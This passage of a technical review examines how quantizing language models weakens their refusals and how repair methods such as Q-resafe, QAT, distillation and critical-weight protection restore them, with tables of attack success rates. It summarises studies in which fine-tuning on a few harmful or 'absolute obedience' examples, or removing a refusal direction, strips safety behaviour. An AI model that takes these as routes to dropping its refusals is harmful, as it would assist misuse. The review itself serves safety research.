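They conclude that their squared-gradient score outperforms SNIP, but the results for refusals are mixed. At every share, SNIP had the lower ASR on Do-Not-Answer and their score had the lower ASR on HEx-PHI, though two of the three HEx-PHI differences amount to three requests each. The choice of β also matters about as much as the choice of score. At 60%, the Do-Not-Answer ASR was 5.1% with β = 0.5, 4.3% with β = 1 and 5.3% with β = 1.5. The main results use β = 1, the most favourable of the three values.

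The higher recovery shares come from the untrained version of Chen and colleagues' repair, which uses SNIP scores to choose the weights it keeps at 16 bits. It recovered 89% to 102% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's losses under AWQ. Gemma-7B-Instruct lost 5.7 to 7.5 points, depending on the sampling setting, and the repair recovered 88% to 95% of them.

Their 8-bit results raise doubts about whether rounding errors caused those losses. An 8-bit grid has sixteen times as many points as a 4-bit one, so its rounding errors are about a sixteenth of the size. But with AWQ at top-p 0.7, Llama-2 still lost 14.0 points at 8 bits, compared with 17.3 at 4 bits, and Gemma lost 7.3, compared with 7.5. Losses that shrink so little probably have some other cause, such as a difference in software or prompt format. If the protected copies didn't share that difference, their recovery would have little to do with which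 weights stayed exact. Chen and colleagues mention no such difference, but they don't explain why the losses barely shrank.

### The cost in memory and speed

If a share k of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest go to 4, the average is 16k + 4(1 − k), or 4 + 12k bits per weight. The software also has to know which weights are which. The simplest record is a marker of one bit for every weight. For a model with 8 billion parameters, leaving out the scales, this gives:

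| Version | Average bits per weight | With markers | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 16 bits | 16 | none needed | 16 GB |
| 60% at 16 bits | 11.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 GB |
| 40% at 16 bits | 8.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 GB |
| 20% at 16 bits | 6.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 GB |
| All at 8 bits | 8 | none needed | 8 GB |
| All at 4 bits | 4 | none needed | 4 GB |

With these markers, a mixed copy is smaller than a plain 8-bit copy only if it keeps less than a quarter of its weights at 16 bits. Chen and colleagues' untrained variant keeps 60% by default, though they list it as 4-bit. It would shrink Llama-2-7B-Chat from 12.6 GB to about 8.8 GB, not counting the markers, while storing every weight at 4 bits would shrink it to about 3.2 GB.

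Protecting only the 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues identified would take much less memory, at an average of 4.4 bits per weight plus the record of their positions. Methods that aim for general accuracy normally protect small shares. *WINDQuant* (2026), a method for choosing bit-widths throughout a model, usually protects 2% to 3% of the weights at 8 bits, adding at most 0.12 bits per weight to a 4-bit model. The smallest share that Al Hakim and colleagues tried was 20%.

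Plain 8-bit storage is therefore the natural alternative, and it did well in their own tests of FP8 and LLM.int8(), which store both weights and activations in 8 bits. With either format, all three models stayed within 1 point of the original's ASR on HEx-PHI and within 1.1 points of its share of safe English replies on MultiJail. The exception was Gemma on Do-Not-Answer, where both formats raised the ASR by more than 2 points, compared with 1.1 points for the protected AWQ copy. But SmoothQuant, a third 8-bit method, damaged Gemma so badly that nearly all its replies were nonsense.

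Al Hakim and colleagues say that their method maintains efficiency, but they report no measurements of speed or memory. Speed depends mainly on how many bits the processor has to read, so a copy with 12.2 bits per weight can run at most about 1.3 times as fast as the 16-bit original, compared with 2 times for an 8-bit copy and 4 times for a 4-bit one.

The real speed could be lower, because the protected weights are scattered through each matrix and processors work best on large blocks in a single format. AWQ's scaling can't easily replace higher precision for these weights, since it applies one factor to an entire input channel.

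Varying precision between layers is easier on hardware than varying it between individual weights. According to *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021), a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit layers ran up to 50% faster on one graphics processor than 8 bits throughout. Protecting whole layers could therefore be practical. However, SNIP and the squared-gradient score both choose individual weights.

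### Why would a protected copy refuse more than the original?

After protection, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies more often than the original model did, at 66.1% compared with 15.2% in Korean and 89.1% compared with 31.9% in Arabic. The Korean result would be a recovery share of about 1,000%. These results don't fit the idea that protection works by preserving the original weights. If it did, a protected copy should behave more like the original as the protected share grows, until at 100% it is the original.

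In the original model, 58.1% of the Korean replies were invalid and 26.3% were unsafe. Al Hakim and colleagues don't report the invalid share for the protected copy, but its reported safe share of 66.1% means that at most 33.9% of its replies were invalid, a drop of at least 24 points. Rounding 40% of a model's weights is unlikely to make its Korean more coherent. A change in the prompt format or generation settings could explain the drop, although the paper describes none. A lucky pattern of rounding errors could also have raised the safe share, but the shifts that Kaya measured from such patterns were around 10 points, and the gain here was about 50. The original model's safe share varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which is also far too little to explain the gain.

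The English results for the same model show a similar problem on a smaller scale. On Do-Not-Answer, plain AWQ and the original both had an ASR of about 6%, but all six mixed copies had lower ASRs. On HEx-PHI, the squared-gradient copies became safer as the protected share fell from 60% to 20%. Preserving the original weights wouldn't explain either result. On SafetyBench, the copy that kept 20% of its weights exact scored 73.8%, below both the original's 76.5% and plain AWQ's 75.9%. The mixed copies must therefore differ from plain AWQ in more than the number of rounded weights.

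In a milder case, Chen and colleagues kept the selected weights of Llama-2 at 16 bits and used their 8-bit setting for the rest. The ASR was 0.4 to 4.4 points lower than the original model's under all six sampling settings.

Like Chen and colleagues, Al Hakim and colleagues report no over-refusal test. They did run AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older model. The protected Llama-3.1-8B won 74.4% of its comparisons and the original won 66.8% of its own, so the protected copy hadn't started refusing everything. But AlpacaEval doesn't test whether it refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Plain AWQ also raised the win rate, by 5.2 points for Llama and 5.8 for Qwen. It isn't obvious how rounding could improve a model's answers that much, which is another reason to suspect that the originals and the AWQ copies ran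 under different conditions.

### Would random weights do as well?

Keeping any 60% of the weights exact should help. Choosing them at random removes about 60% of the total squared rounding error and reduces the typical size of the overall error to √0.4, or 63%, of what it was. To show that safety-critical weights matter, a study has to show that keeping them exact works better than keeping the same share of randomly chosen weights exact. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Al Hakim and colleagues report this comparison.

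Lin and colleagues ran this control for general accuracy while developing AWQ. Keeping randomly chosen weights at 16 bits was not effective, but keeping weights chosen by their activations was. The control matters even more when 60% of weights are protected, since any selection then covers most of the model. One random selection wouldn't be enough, because Kaya's randomly perturbed copies of Llama-3.2-3B differed from each other by up to 14 points.

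Al Hakim and colleagues tested an inverted fairness score, which keeps the 60% of weights that their fairness score ranks lowest. On Gemma, the inverted version scored 64.9 on a combined measure of fairness and language ability, compared with 66.0 for plain AWQ, 66.5 for the normal protected copy and 66.8 for the original. This suggests that the choice of weights has some effect on fairness. But the test compares a good choice with a deliberately bad one, and they report no refusal rates for the inverted version.

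*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a random control for pruning LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that reads images as well as text. To find the components that matter most for refusing, the researchers ran the model on a harmful input, replaced one component's activations with those from a matching harmless input, and measured how far the model's preference between refusing and complying moved. The components were attention blocks, the feed-forward blocks that follow them, and the projector, which passes image features to the language model.

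They then pruned different sets of components to 50% sparsity and tested the model on 420 harmful inputs:

| Components pruned | Coherent refusals | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| The 30 rated most important for refusing | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| 30 at random, average of ten draws | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| The other 51 | 27.7% | 12.6% |
| The projector alone | 35.8% | 1.0% |

Pruning the 30 supposedly safety-critical components reduced refusals no more than pruning 30 random ones. A random 30 of the 81 components would include about 11 of the critical ones, which makes that comparison less clear. Pruning only the other 51 avoids this overlap. It lowered refusals by 11.3 points, or 0.22 per component, the same per-component drop as for the 30 critical ones.

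Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusing depends on a pathway distributed across the middle layers. Their result is compatible with the 3% that Wei and colleagues found, because a component contains millions of weights and pruning may have spared the few that matter. LLaVA was also a weak test case, since it refused only 39% of the harmful inputs before compression. But its components had looked important when Elluru and colleagues changed them one at a time, and that importance didn't predict the effect of compression. SNIP and squared gradients also rate each weight separately, while quantization changes billions of weights at once.

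## What happens to refusals when a model is trained with rounding switched on?

Quantization-aware training (QAT) often brings a low-bit model's general ability close to the original's, but it can remove more refusals than rounding alone, probably because the training text seldom contains refusals. Training the rounded model to copy the original's predictions should avoid much of this damage, and NVIDIA has shown that this method works well for mathematics and code. Very few published experiments test whether any form of QAT preserves refusals.

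### Getting a gradient past the rounding

QAT keeps two versions of every weight, a precise one, w, and a rounded one, ŵ. In the forward pass the model makes its predictions with ŵ, so the loss includes the effect of rounding. In the backward pass, the training software works out how the loss L would change if ŵ changed slightly. Because the true slope of the rounding step is almost always zero, the straight-through estimator passes this gradient on to w unchanged:

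∂L/∂w ≈ ∂L/∂ŵ

The optimizer then updates w, and the software rounds it again for the next step. When training ends, the developer keeps only the rounded weights.

Suppose the grid has a step of 0.1, w is 0.37 and the loss is ½(ŵ − 0.3)². The rounded weight ŵ is 0.4, so the gradient is 0.1, and with a learning rate of 0.1 each update subtracts 0.01 from w. After three updates w is 0.34, ŵ drops to 0.3 and the loss falls to zero. The true slope of the rounding function is zero at 0.37, so using it would have left w unchanged. If training had kept only the rounded weight, each update would have taken it from 0.4 to 0.39, which rounds back to 0.4.

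The estimator is only an approximation, so if the ideal value were 0.36, ŵ would keep switching between 0.3 and 0.4. QAT doesn't necessarily speed up training, either, because some methods only simulate low-bit numbers, as Hao, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models*.

QLoRA avoids the zero-slope problem. It rounds the original weights to 4 bits once, freezes them, and trains a low-rank adapter at higher precision. Each layer computes Ŵx + BAx, where Ŵ is the rounded weights and BA is the adapter. Only B and A change, so no gradient has to pass through a rounding step. The adapter can learn to offset some of the rounding error. A PyTorch tutorial (2026) lists QAT and QLoRA as separate techniques, but safety studies often count QLoRA as a kind of QAT.

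Removing a QLoRA adapter restores the rounded model as it was before training. Testing the model with and without the adapter therefore separates the refusals lost to rounding from those lost to training.

### Why ordinary text can cost refusals

Quantization-aware training normally uses the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning, the cross-entropy −log p(next token), which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose the original model refuses a certain kind of request 90% of the time, but the training text contains refusals for only half of such requests and answers for the rest. The loss then pulls the model towards refusing 50% of the time. If the text contains no such requests, the loss has no term that keeps the refusal rate at 90%, and training on other text can shift it by changing the same weights.

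Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, measured how far quantization-aware training (QAT) can move a model from the original. They used NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which every 16 values share a scale. They trained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on about 0.3 billion tokens of its own fine-tuning data, then tested it on 5,000 held-out samples. After QAT, its cross-entropy was 0.408, the same as the original's, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.311 per token. The trained model therefore predicted the text as well as the original did, but its predictions were rather different.

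If the chance of refusing at the first word of a reply drops from 90% to 50%, the divergence at that word is about 0.37. The QAT model's average over all tokens was nearly as large, at 0.311. Xin and colleagues describe QAT as, in effect, an additional stage of post-training.

The damage was worst in models that had learned their skills through reinforcement learning. AceReason Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way for mathematics and code, scored 63.5% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. PTQ lowered this to 58.7% and QAT to 46.1%. The QAT data came from an earlier stage of the model's training, so the model partly relearned what it had done before reinforcement learning. Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach refusals too, so QAT could weaken refusals in the same way, but Xin and colleagues didn't measure refusals when they compared QAT with other methods.

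### QAT and PTQ in 66 quantized models

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of refusals in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They assessed 66 quantized variants made with four post-training quantization methods and two quantization-aware training (QAT) methods, QLoRA and training with the straight-through estimator. Both types could weaken safety, and the QAT methods did worse. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, adds that the QAT models were sometimes less safe than uncensored models.

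Kharinaev and colleagues built their test questions from an existing set of safety prompts. GPT-4o estimated, ten times for each prompt, how likely a model would be to refuse it. They dropped prompts with an average below 50%, then removed poor ones by hand, which left 1,067. Five linguists labelled the replies of four models as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or broken. A judge model, Gemma 2 27B, labelled the rest, and its labels matched the human labels 92% of the time.

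An early version of the study covered only PTQ, and its results show how much the damage varies even without training. The table gives the share of replies that the judge model labelled safe:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
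| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| Refusal direction removed, not quantized | 63.3% | not tested |

QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Averaging over PTQ methods therefore hides large differences, as would averaging over QAT methods. The "uncensored" Llama model in the last row gave safe replies 30 percentage points less often than the original, yet both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test.

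Le suggests two reasons for the poor QAT results: the model forgets its earlier safety training, and important weights lose precision. Important weights also lose precision in PTQ copies, so forgetting better explains the gap between PTQ and QAT. Forgetting also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that training on a few harmful answers destroyed most refusals even at full precision. Settling the question for ordinary text would require a full-precision control trained on the same text as the QAT models.

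Le's initial experiment includes such a control, though with harmful text. Le trained low-rank adapters on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, once on Llama-2-7B-Chat and once on a GPTQ copy of it. The ASR was 89.4% for the full-precision model and 83.7% for the quantized one. Rounding did not make this training more dangerous, but the harmful examples were so effective that rounding could have added little.

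*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reaches the opposite conclusion, reporting that quantized models lose safety much more easily during fine-tuning than full-precision ones. It attributes this to rounding errors, which first shift the model's safety behaviour and then distort the training path. Chen and colleagues' results fall between the two, with some extra damage in the quantized models. The effect of rounding may well depend on the training data and how much refusal it leaves intact.

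### Copying the full-precision model

Quantization-aware distillation (QAD) keeps the rounding but trains the rounded model (the student) to match the predictions of the original full-precision model (the teacher). Both models are given the same text, and training minimizes KL(teacher, student), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions over the whole vocabulary. In the earlier example, the teacher refuses with probability 0.9, so the loss is lowest when the student also refuses with probability 0.9, even if the text answers the request.

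In Xin and colleagues' experiment, the divergence from the original fell to 0.004 under QAD, compared with 0.311 under QAT. The cross-entropy was slightly higher, at 0.416, because the student was no longer trying to fit the text. QAD also recovered more general ability:

| Model and test | Original | PTQ | QAT | QAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B, AIME 2025 | 46.0% | 32.3% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
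| Nemotron Nano 9B, AIME 2025 | 71.1% | 69.8% | 67.1% | 71.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B, instruction following | 90.3% | 89.8% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| AceReason 7B, AIME 2025 | 63.5% | 58.7% | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| AceReason 7B, programming | 54.3% | 52.0% | 45.9% | 53.3% |

These results slightly overstate how well the trained models do, because Xin and colleagues chose among ten checkpoints by their average score on the same benchmarks. QAT isn't always worse than QAD; it did about as well for a vision-language model with only one stage of fine-tuning.

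A low average divergence doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its refusals. The held-out samples averaged about 1,600 tokens each. If every sample contained one opening where the chance of refusing had dropped from 90% to 50%, the average would rise by only 0.0002, so a model with a divergence of 0.004 could easily have drops this large.

The choice of text still matters, but apparently less than it does for QAT. When Xin and colleagues distilled AceReason on code alone, it recovered 3.3 of the 4.8 points it had lost on AIME 2025, the same as with mathematics and code together. On AIME 2024, it recovered 1.6 of 3.6 points with code alone and 2.3 with both. So distilling on ordinary text might restore some refusals even if the text contained none. But mathematics and code both involve long reasoning, and refusing has less in common with either. With random tokens, the model scored below PTQ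 on one competition and above it on the other.

Adding harmful requests to the training data would be more direct, and the original model could write the replies. Xin and colleagues found that text generated by the original model worked about as well as that model's fine-tuning data. This approach should carry less risk of over-refusal than training on refusals alone, because the student copies the original's probabilities on harmless requests too. The student would also copy the original's weaknesses, so it would still answer harmful requests that the original answers.

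The main drawback is the amount of compute required. Xin and colleagues used 0.3 to 6 billion tokens, depending on the model. The usual estimate is six operations per weight per token to train the student and two to run the teacher, which gives about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations for the 49-billion-parameter model. A processor sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would take roughly 80 hours to do this, and about 300 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model, which used 6 billion tokens. Tan and colleagues' Q-realign needed less than an hour on a desktop graphics card for a 7-billion-parameter model.

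### Training with a safety objective

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* describes the most direct attempt to protect refusals during low-bit fine-tuning. Its method, ExSQF, initializes the adapters from the rounding error combined with a projection onto a "safety matrix", to counter the initial shift in safety. A refinement step then corrects the drift that built up during training. The paper reports that ExSQF restored safety better than an existing safety-aware method for full-precision models, while preserving performance on the fine-tuning task.

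Le tried two simpler corrections, SafeLoRA and SPLoRA, on the adapters trained with harmful examples. SafeLoRA uses the original chat model and its pre-trained version to define a safety-aligned subspace, then projects adapter updates onto it according to how much the projection would change them. On the GPTQ copy, it cut the ASR from 83.7% to 0.2%, a recovery share of more than 99% whatever the original model's ASR was. The summarization score fell only from 44.4 to 44.1. SPLoRA, which prunes or replaces selected adapter updates, cut the ASR to zero but lowered the summarization score to 42.9.

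Those effects are large, but the adapters had learned to comply from harmful examples, and the correction only had to undo that learning. Any damage to refusals from the original rounding is in the frozen weights, which SafeLoRA doesn't change. The method also needs the pre-trained checkpoint, and Le reports no test for over-refusal.

A preference loss could also address errors in the frozen weights. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) introduces QDPO, which applies DPO to pairs of answers to the same prompt. The full-precision model generates the preferred answer and the quantized model generates the rejected one, so the pairs need no human labels. QDPO aims to restore conversational ability, but the same method could work on harmful requests. Training on these pairs would teach the quantized model to refuse where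 it complies but the original refuses, and to answer again where it has become too cautious.

Most pairs might contain two differently worded refusals, and DPO would then lower the probability of one relative to the other, which would not make the model safer. Keeping only pairs in which one model refuses and the other answers would fix this, but would require generating many more replies than the training uses. Chen and colleagues apply DPO as a separate repair step after QAT.

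### Models trained in low precision by their developers

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI post-trained both models with their expert weights in MXFP4, a format that uses 4.25 bits per weight. Users therefore don't depend on someone else rounding those weights later. The expert weights belong to sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens, and they make up more than 90% of the parameters. The larger model fits on one 80 GB processor, and the smaller one runs with 16 GB of memory.

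The gpt-oss model card describes quantization during post-training as a whole, without singling out the safety stage. Developers normally teach refusals during post-training, so the model's safety training probably ran with rounding on. If so, the model learned to refuse with its rounding errors already present. This isn't enough to calculate a recovery share, which would require a full-precision model with the same training.

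For NVIDIA's NVFP4 releases, Xin and colleagues instead started from finished full-precision models, so any safety training came before the rounding. They then ran the distillation on fine-tuning data on subjects such as mathematics, code and science, in some cases with text generated from reinforcement-learning prompts. According to *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), distillation is attractive in practice partly because developers don't have to repeat every stage of post-training in low precision. But they don't repeat the safety stages either, so they rely on the quantized model to learn refusals from the teacher's probabilities.

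*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a more recent model made in the same way. Its developers sampled 10 billion tokens from the original fine-tuning mixture, then trained the model to match the full-precision model's predictions while rounding its weights in every forward pass. This training would have included safety examples only if the sample contained them.

### What a fair test would compare

To show that QAT with a safety objective preserves refusals, an experiment has to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the rounding. It could train copies of one chat model on two datasets, ordinary text and the same text with refusals added. For each dataset, one copy would be trained with rounding on, and another would be trained at full precision and then quantized to the same format with PTQ. If refusals survive equally well under both methods, training with rounding on adds no safety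 benefit, and the developer could fine-tune at full precision and quantize afterwards. Distillation on both datasets would show whether the original model's probabilities can replace written refusals. A PTQ copy with no further training would show how much quantization alone weakens refusals.

All the versions should get the same harmful requests, along with harmless ones in a similar style, and several training runs would show how much the results vary by chance. Kaya's criterion for equivalence would suit this test. It counts two models as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference between them lies between −5 and +5 points. With 562 requests and a judge model, the interval for Llama-3.2-3B was −3 to +3 points, which passes. With the smaller set of human labels, it was −9.1 to +10.7, so the human check would need many more than the 400 pairs of replies that Kaya labelled across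 three models.

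## How does a short round of safety training repair a quantized model?

About an hour of training can restore most of the refusals that a quantized model has lost, according to experiments by Chen and colleagues. Their method, Q-resafe, uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train an already quantized model to prefer the full-precision model's answers to its own. It lowered the attack success rate of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat to 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the original. But the experiments cover only two older models, and the paper reports no test of whether the repaired models also refuse more harmless requests.

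### Pairing the two models' answers

Q-resafe builds its training pairs the same way as QDPO, the earlier method for restoring conversational ability. For each prompt x, it labels the full-precision model's answer y_w as preferred and the quantized model's answer y_l as rejected.

Chen and colleagues suggest using another well-aligned model if the original is unavailable. The repaired model would then learn to refuse what that model refuses, which may differ from what the original refused.

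The QDPO paper, *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment*, explains why such pairs might work. The researchers compared the answers of 4-bit and 16-bit models to 1,000 instructions and found that most of the difference came from the first token on which the models disagreed. Later rounding errors and errors in the KV cache contributed less.

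In one example, the full-precision Mi:dm-7B gave "musical" a 46.1% probability of being the next word and "visual" 14.9%. After 4-bit AWQ quantization, the probabilities were 17.4% and 32.4%, so the model chose "visual" and the rest of the sentence went wrong. Training with QDPO changed them to 29.5% and 23.0%, making "musical" the likelier word again. A similar change in the opening words of a refusal can turn it into compliance, but the QDPO experiments covered conversation, not refusals.

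### The loss and one numerical step

Let Q₀ be the weights of the quantized model before repair and Q the weights during training. Q-resafe minimizes the usual DPO loss, with the damaged model as the reference:

L = −log σ( β log[π_Q(y_w|x) / π_Q₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π_Q(y_l|x) / π_Q₀(y_l|x)] )

At the start Q equals Q₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +20 for the preferred answer and −30 for the rejected one. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.01, which gives

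margin = 0.01 · (20 − (−30)) = 0.5

L = −log σ(0.5) = 0.474

For answers of 100 tokens, these ratios mean that each token of the preferred answer has become about 22% more likely on average, and each token of the rejected answer about 26% less likely. Despite this large change, the loss has fallen by less than a third. With β = 0.1, the same ratios would give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, so training on this pair would nearly have stopped. A β of 0.01 therefore lets the model move much further from its reference.

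### Why the repair can overshoot

A simple calculation, not in the paper, shows where this loss leads. Suppose the original model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and the quantized model refuses it 60% of the time. Treat all refusals as one answer and all compliant replies as another. The pairs then fall into three groups:

- In 36% of pairs (0.9 · 0.4), the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies.
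- In 6% (0.1 · 0.6), the preferred answer complies and the rejected one is a refusal.
- In the other 58%, both models do the same thing.

Refusing therefore wins six times as often as it loses. The loss is lowest when training multiplies the quantized model's odds of refusing by 6^(1/β). Those odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. With β = 1, they rise to 9, which matches the original model's 90% refusal rate. With β = 0.01, the multiplier is 6^100, so the model with the lowest loss refuses essentially every time.

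A short training run stops long before that point. Chen and colleagues' patched models still answer slightly more harmful requests than the originals, so they show no sign of overshooting. But nothing in the loss would stop the model once it matched the original. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the original's answers has that stopping point, because its loss is lowest at a refusal rate of 90%.

The calculation also applies to harmless requests, where a repair can either increase or decrease refusals. Kaya found that Qwen2.5-3B refused 26.0% of XSTest's safe requests at full precision and 6.4 points fewer at 4 bits, although that drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A perfect repair would bring those unwanted refusals back, and one that overshot would add more. 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious on harmless requests written like jailbreaks, and the same training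 would push a model like that towards answering them.

### Fitting the correction to the grid

Q-resafe trains a low-rank correction AB and rounds it before adding it to the quantized weights:

Q = Q₀ + Quant(M ⊙ AB)

M is a mask with a 1 for every weight that training may change and a 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Each training step goes as follows:

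1. Every K steps, the method scores the current weights with SNIP and selects the top 60%. K is 1,000 in the main experiments.
2. It converts this selection into separate masks for A and B.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss and updates only the unmasked entries of A and B.
4. It multiplies A by B, rounds the product to the quantized model's format and adds it to Q₀.

Recomputing the mask allows for the fact that the most important weights change as the model does.

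Rounding keeps the model small but erases corrections of less than half a grid step. If the grid step is 0.1, a correction of 0.03 to a weight of 0.4 rounds to zero, while a correction of 0.07 rounds to 0.1 and moves the weight to 0.5. A and B stay at higher precision during training, so small updates can build up until the correction is large enough to change the rounded weight. As in quantization-aware training, this requires a way to pass gradients through the rounding operation, such as the straight-through estimator.

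The paper requires the correction to use the same format, but this doesn't determine whether it also uses the same scale. A finer scale would keep more detail, but the sum of the correction and the quantized weights would no longer lie on the original grid. NF4, one of the formats that Chen and colleagues patch, has unevenly spaced grid points, so adding two NF4 values usually gives a number that NF4 can't represent. In either case, the correction would have to stay separate, or the sum would need rounding again.

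The mask has a similar problem, because each entry of AB combines a whole row of A with a whole column of B. To guarantee that one weight stays fixed, training generally has to freeze that entire row and column, which also restricts the corrections to other weights. The 40% of weights that weren't selected are scattered through the matrix, so nearly every row and column contains some. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they convert the mask, and the last line of their algorithm adds Quant(AB) without M. The method probably changes some weights it was supposed to leave alone.

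The size of the correction is also unclear, because the main text gives the adapter a rank of 2,048 and the appendix gives 128. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 2,048 has 16.8 million trainable parameters, as many as the matrix itself, so the "low-rank" form would not reduce the number to train. An adapter of rank 128 has a sixteenth as many, which fits the short training times better.

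### How many refusals came back

Chen and colleagues tested Q-resafe with the same three kinds of training text as the other quantization methods. The table compares it at 4 bits with AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, and gives the range across those three:

| Model and training text | Original ASR | Other methods | Q-resafe | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, ordinary conversations | 0.3% | 16.9–42.3% | 1.8% | 91–96% |
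| Llama-2, ten obedience examples | 0.3% | 75.5–83.4% | 13.6% | 82–84% |
| Llama-2, ten harmful answers | 0.3% | 71.2–85.3% | 13.5% | 81–84% |
| Gemma, ordinary conversations | 9.2% | 20.7–39.4% | 10.1% | 92–97% |
| Gemma, ten obedience examples | 9.2% | 68.4–69.9% | 14.7% | 91% |
| Gemma, ten harmful answers | 9.2% | 52.9–61.3% | 10.4% | 97–98% |

The recovery share is a range because the paper doesn't identify the quantized model that each repair started from. The estimates in the obedience rows are even rougher because those tests used a system prompt demanding absolute obedience and the baseline probably did not.

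The rows with harmful answers are hard to interpret because the paper describes the experiment too briefly. According to the algorithm, Q-resafe takes only the prompts from its data and has the two models write new answers. If so, the other methods trained on harmful answers while Q-resafe trained on the original model's refusals of the same requests, and the comparison favors Q-resafe. That would explain why going from 10 to 100 harmful examples raised its ASR on Llama-2 only from 13.5% to 14.1%, while QLoRA's rose from 85.3% to 95.7%. But it wouldn't explain why Q-resafe's ASR was higher after training on these refusals than after training on ordinary conversations. Perhaps Q-resafe was repairing models that had already learned from the harmful answers.

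Training and test requests may also overlap. The harmful training examples and the test requests both come from AdvBench, and the paper doesn't mention removing the training examples from the test. Since the training set includes 100 of the 520 instructions, the model could have seen up to a fifth of the test requests in training.

The repair recovered less at very low precision. At 3 bits, the patched Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 5.9%, compared with 25.4% to 67.3% for the other methods. At 2 bits, its rate was 12.4%, compared with 36.9% to 82.0% for the others, so the share of lost safety that the repair recovered fell to between 67% and 85%.

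In a further test, Chen and colleagues patched three formats from bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library:

| Format | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8(), 8 bits | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| NF4, 4 bits | 23.9% | 5.5% |
| FP4, 4 bits | 35.2% | 6.0% |

These formats should be the easiest cases to interpret, because they only round the weights, with no training that could have removed refusals. If the original's ASR was 0.3%, the recovery shares are 74%, 78% and 84%. However, the paper normally uses a decoding attack to test quantizers that involve no fine-tuning, and the full-precision Llama-2 had an ASR of 18.2% to 29.8% under that attack. If this test also used the attack, LLM.int8() and NF4 may have lost no refusals, and the patch may have made the model refuse more than the original did.

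An ASR of 19.2% would be surprising for 8-bit rounding alone, because LLM.int8() changed the ASR of three newer models only slightly in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*.

The string-matching judge could also overstate the success of a repair that teaches stock refusal phrases. Chen and colleagues checked the judge against a trained classifier only on unpatched models.

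### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training?

Chen and colleagues compared three repairs on 4-bit Llama-2 models, training for two epochs on Alpaca prompts. One of the repairs, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains on the preferred answers alone. The experiments used A100 graphics processors, so a GPU-hour here means one A100 running for an hour.

| Repair | ASR, LLM-QAT model | ASR, QLoRA model | GPU-hours, LLM-QAT model | GPU-hours, QLoRA model |
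|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.4% | 26.9% | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 1.5% | 2.4% | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Q-resafe | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Relative to the ASRs after training on ordinary conversations, SFT recovered 27% of the lost safety in the LLM-QAT model and 37% in the QLoRA model. Plain DPO recovered 93% and 95%, and took only 12% to 14% more computing time. The improvement in refusals therefore came from the choice of loss function, and Q-resafe's other features made the repair faster without improving it.

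DPO may have done better than SFT partly because it directly targets the differences between the quantized model and the original. Most Alpaca prompts are harmless, so most of the preferred answers are ordinary help, and SFT mainly makes such answers more likely. DPO changes the quantized model most where its answers differ from the original's. DPO's small β may also have let it change the model more in the same number of steps. An over-refusal test on all six repaired models would help distinguish these explanations.

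The eightfold reduction from 9.6 GPU-hours to 1.2 is partly because DPO on the LLM-QAT model probably updated every weight. Q-resafe was only about three times as fast as DPO on the QLoRA model, which trains just an adapter.

### Does selecting the weights help?

In an ablation on 4-bit Llama-2, Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that training could change:

| Share updated | ASR | GPU-hours | MT-Bench |
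|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0% | 42.2% | none | 6.4 |

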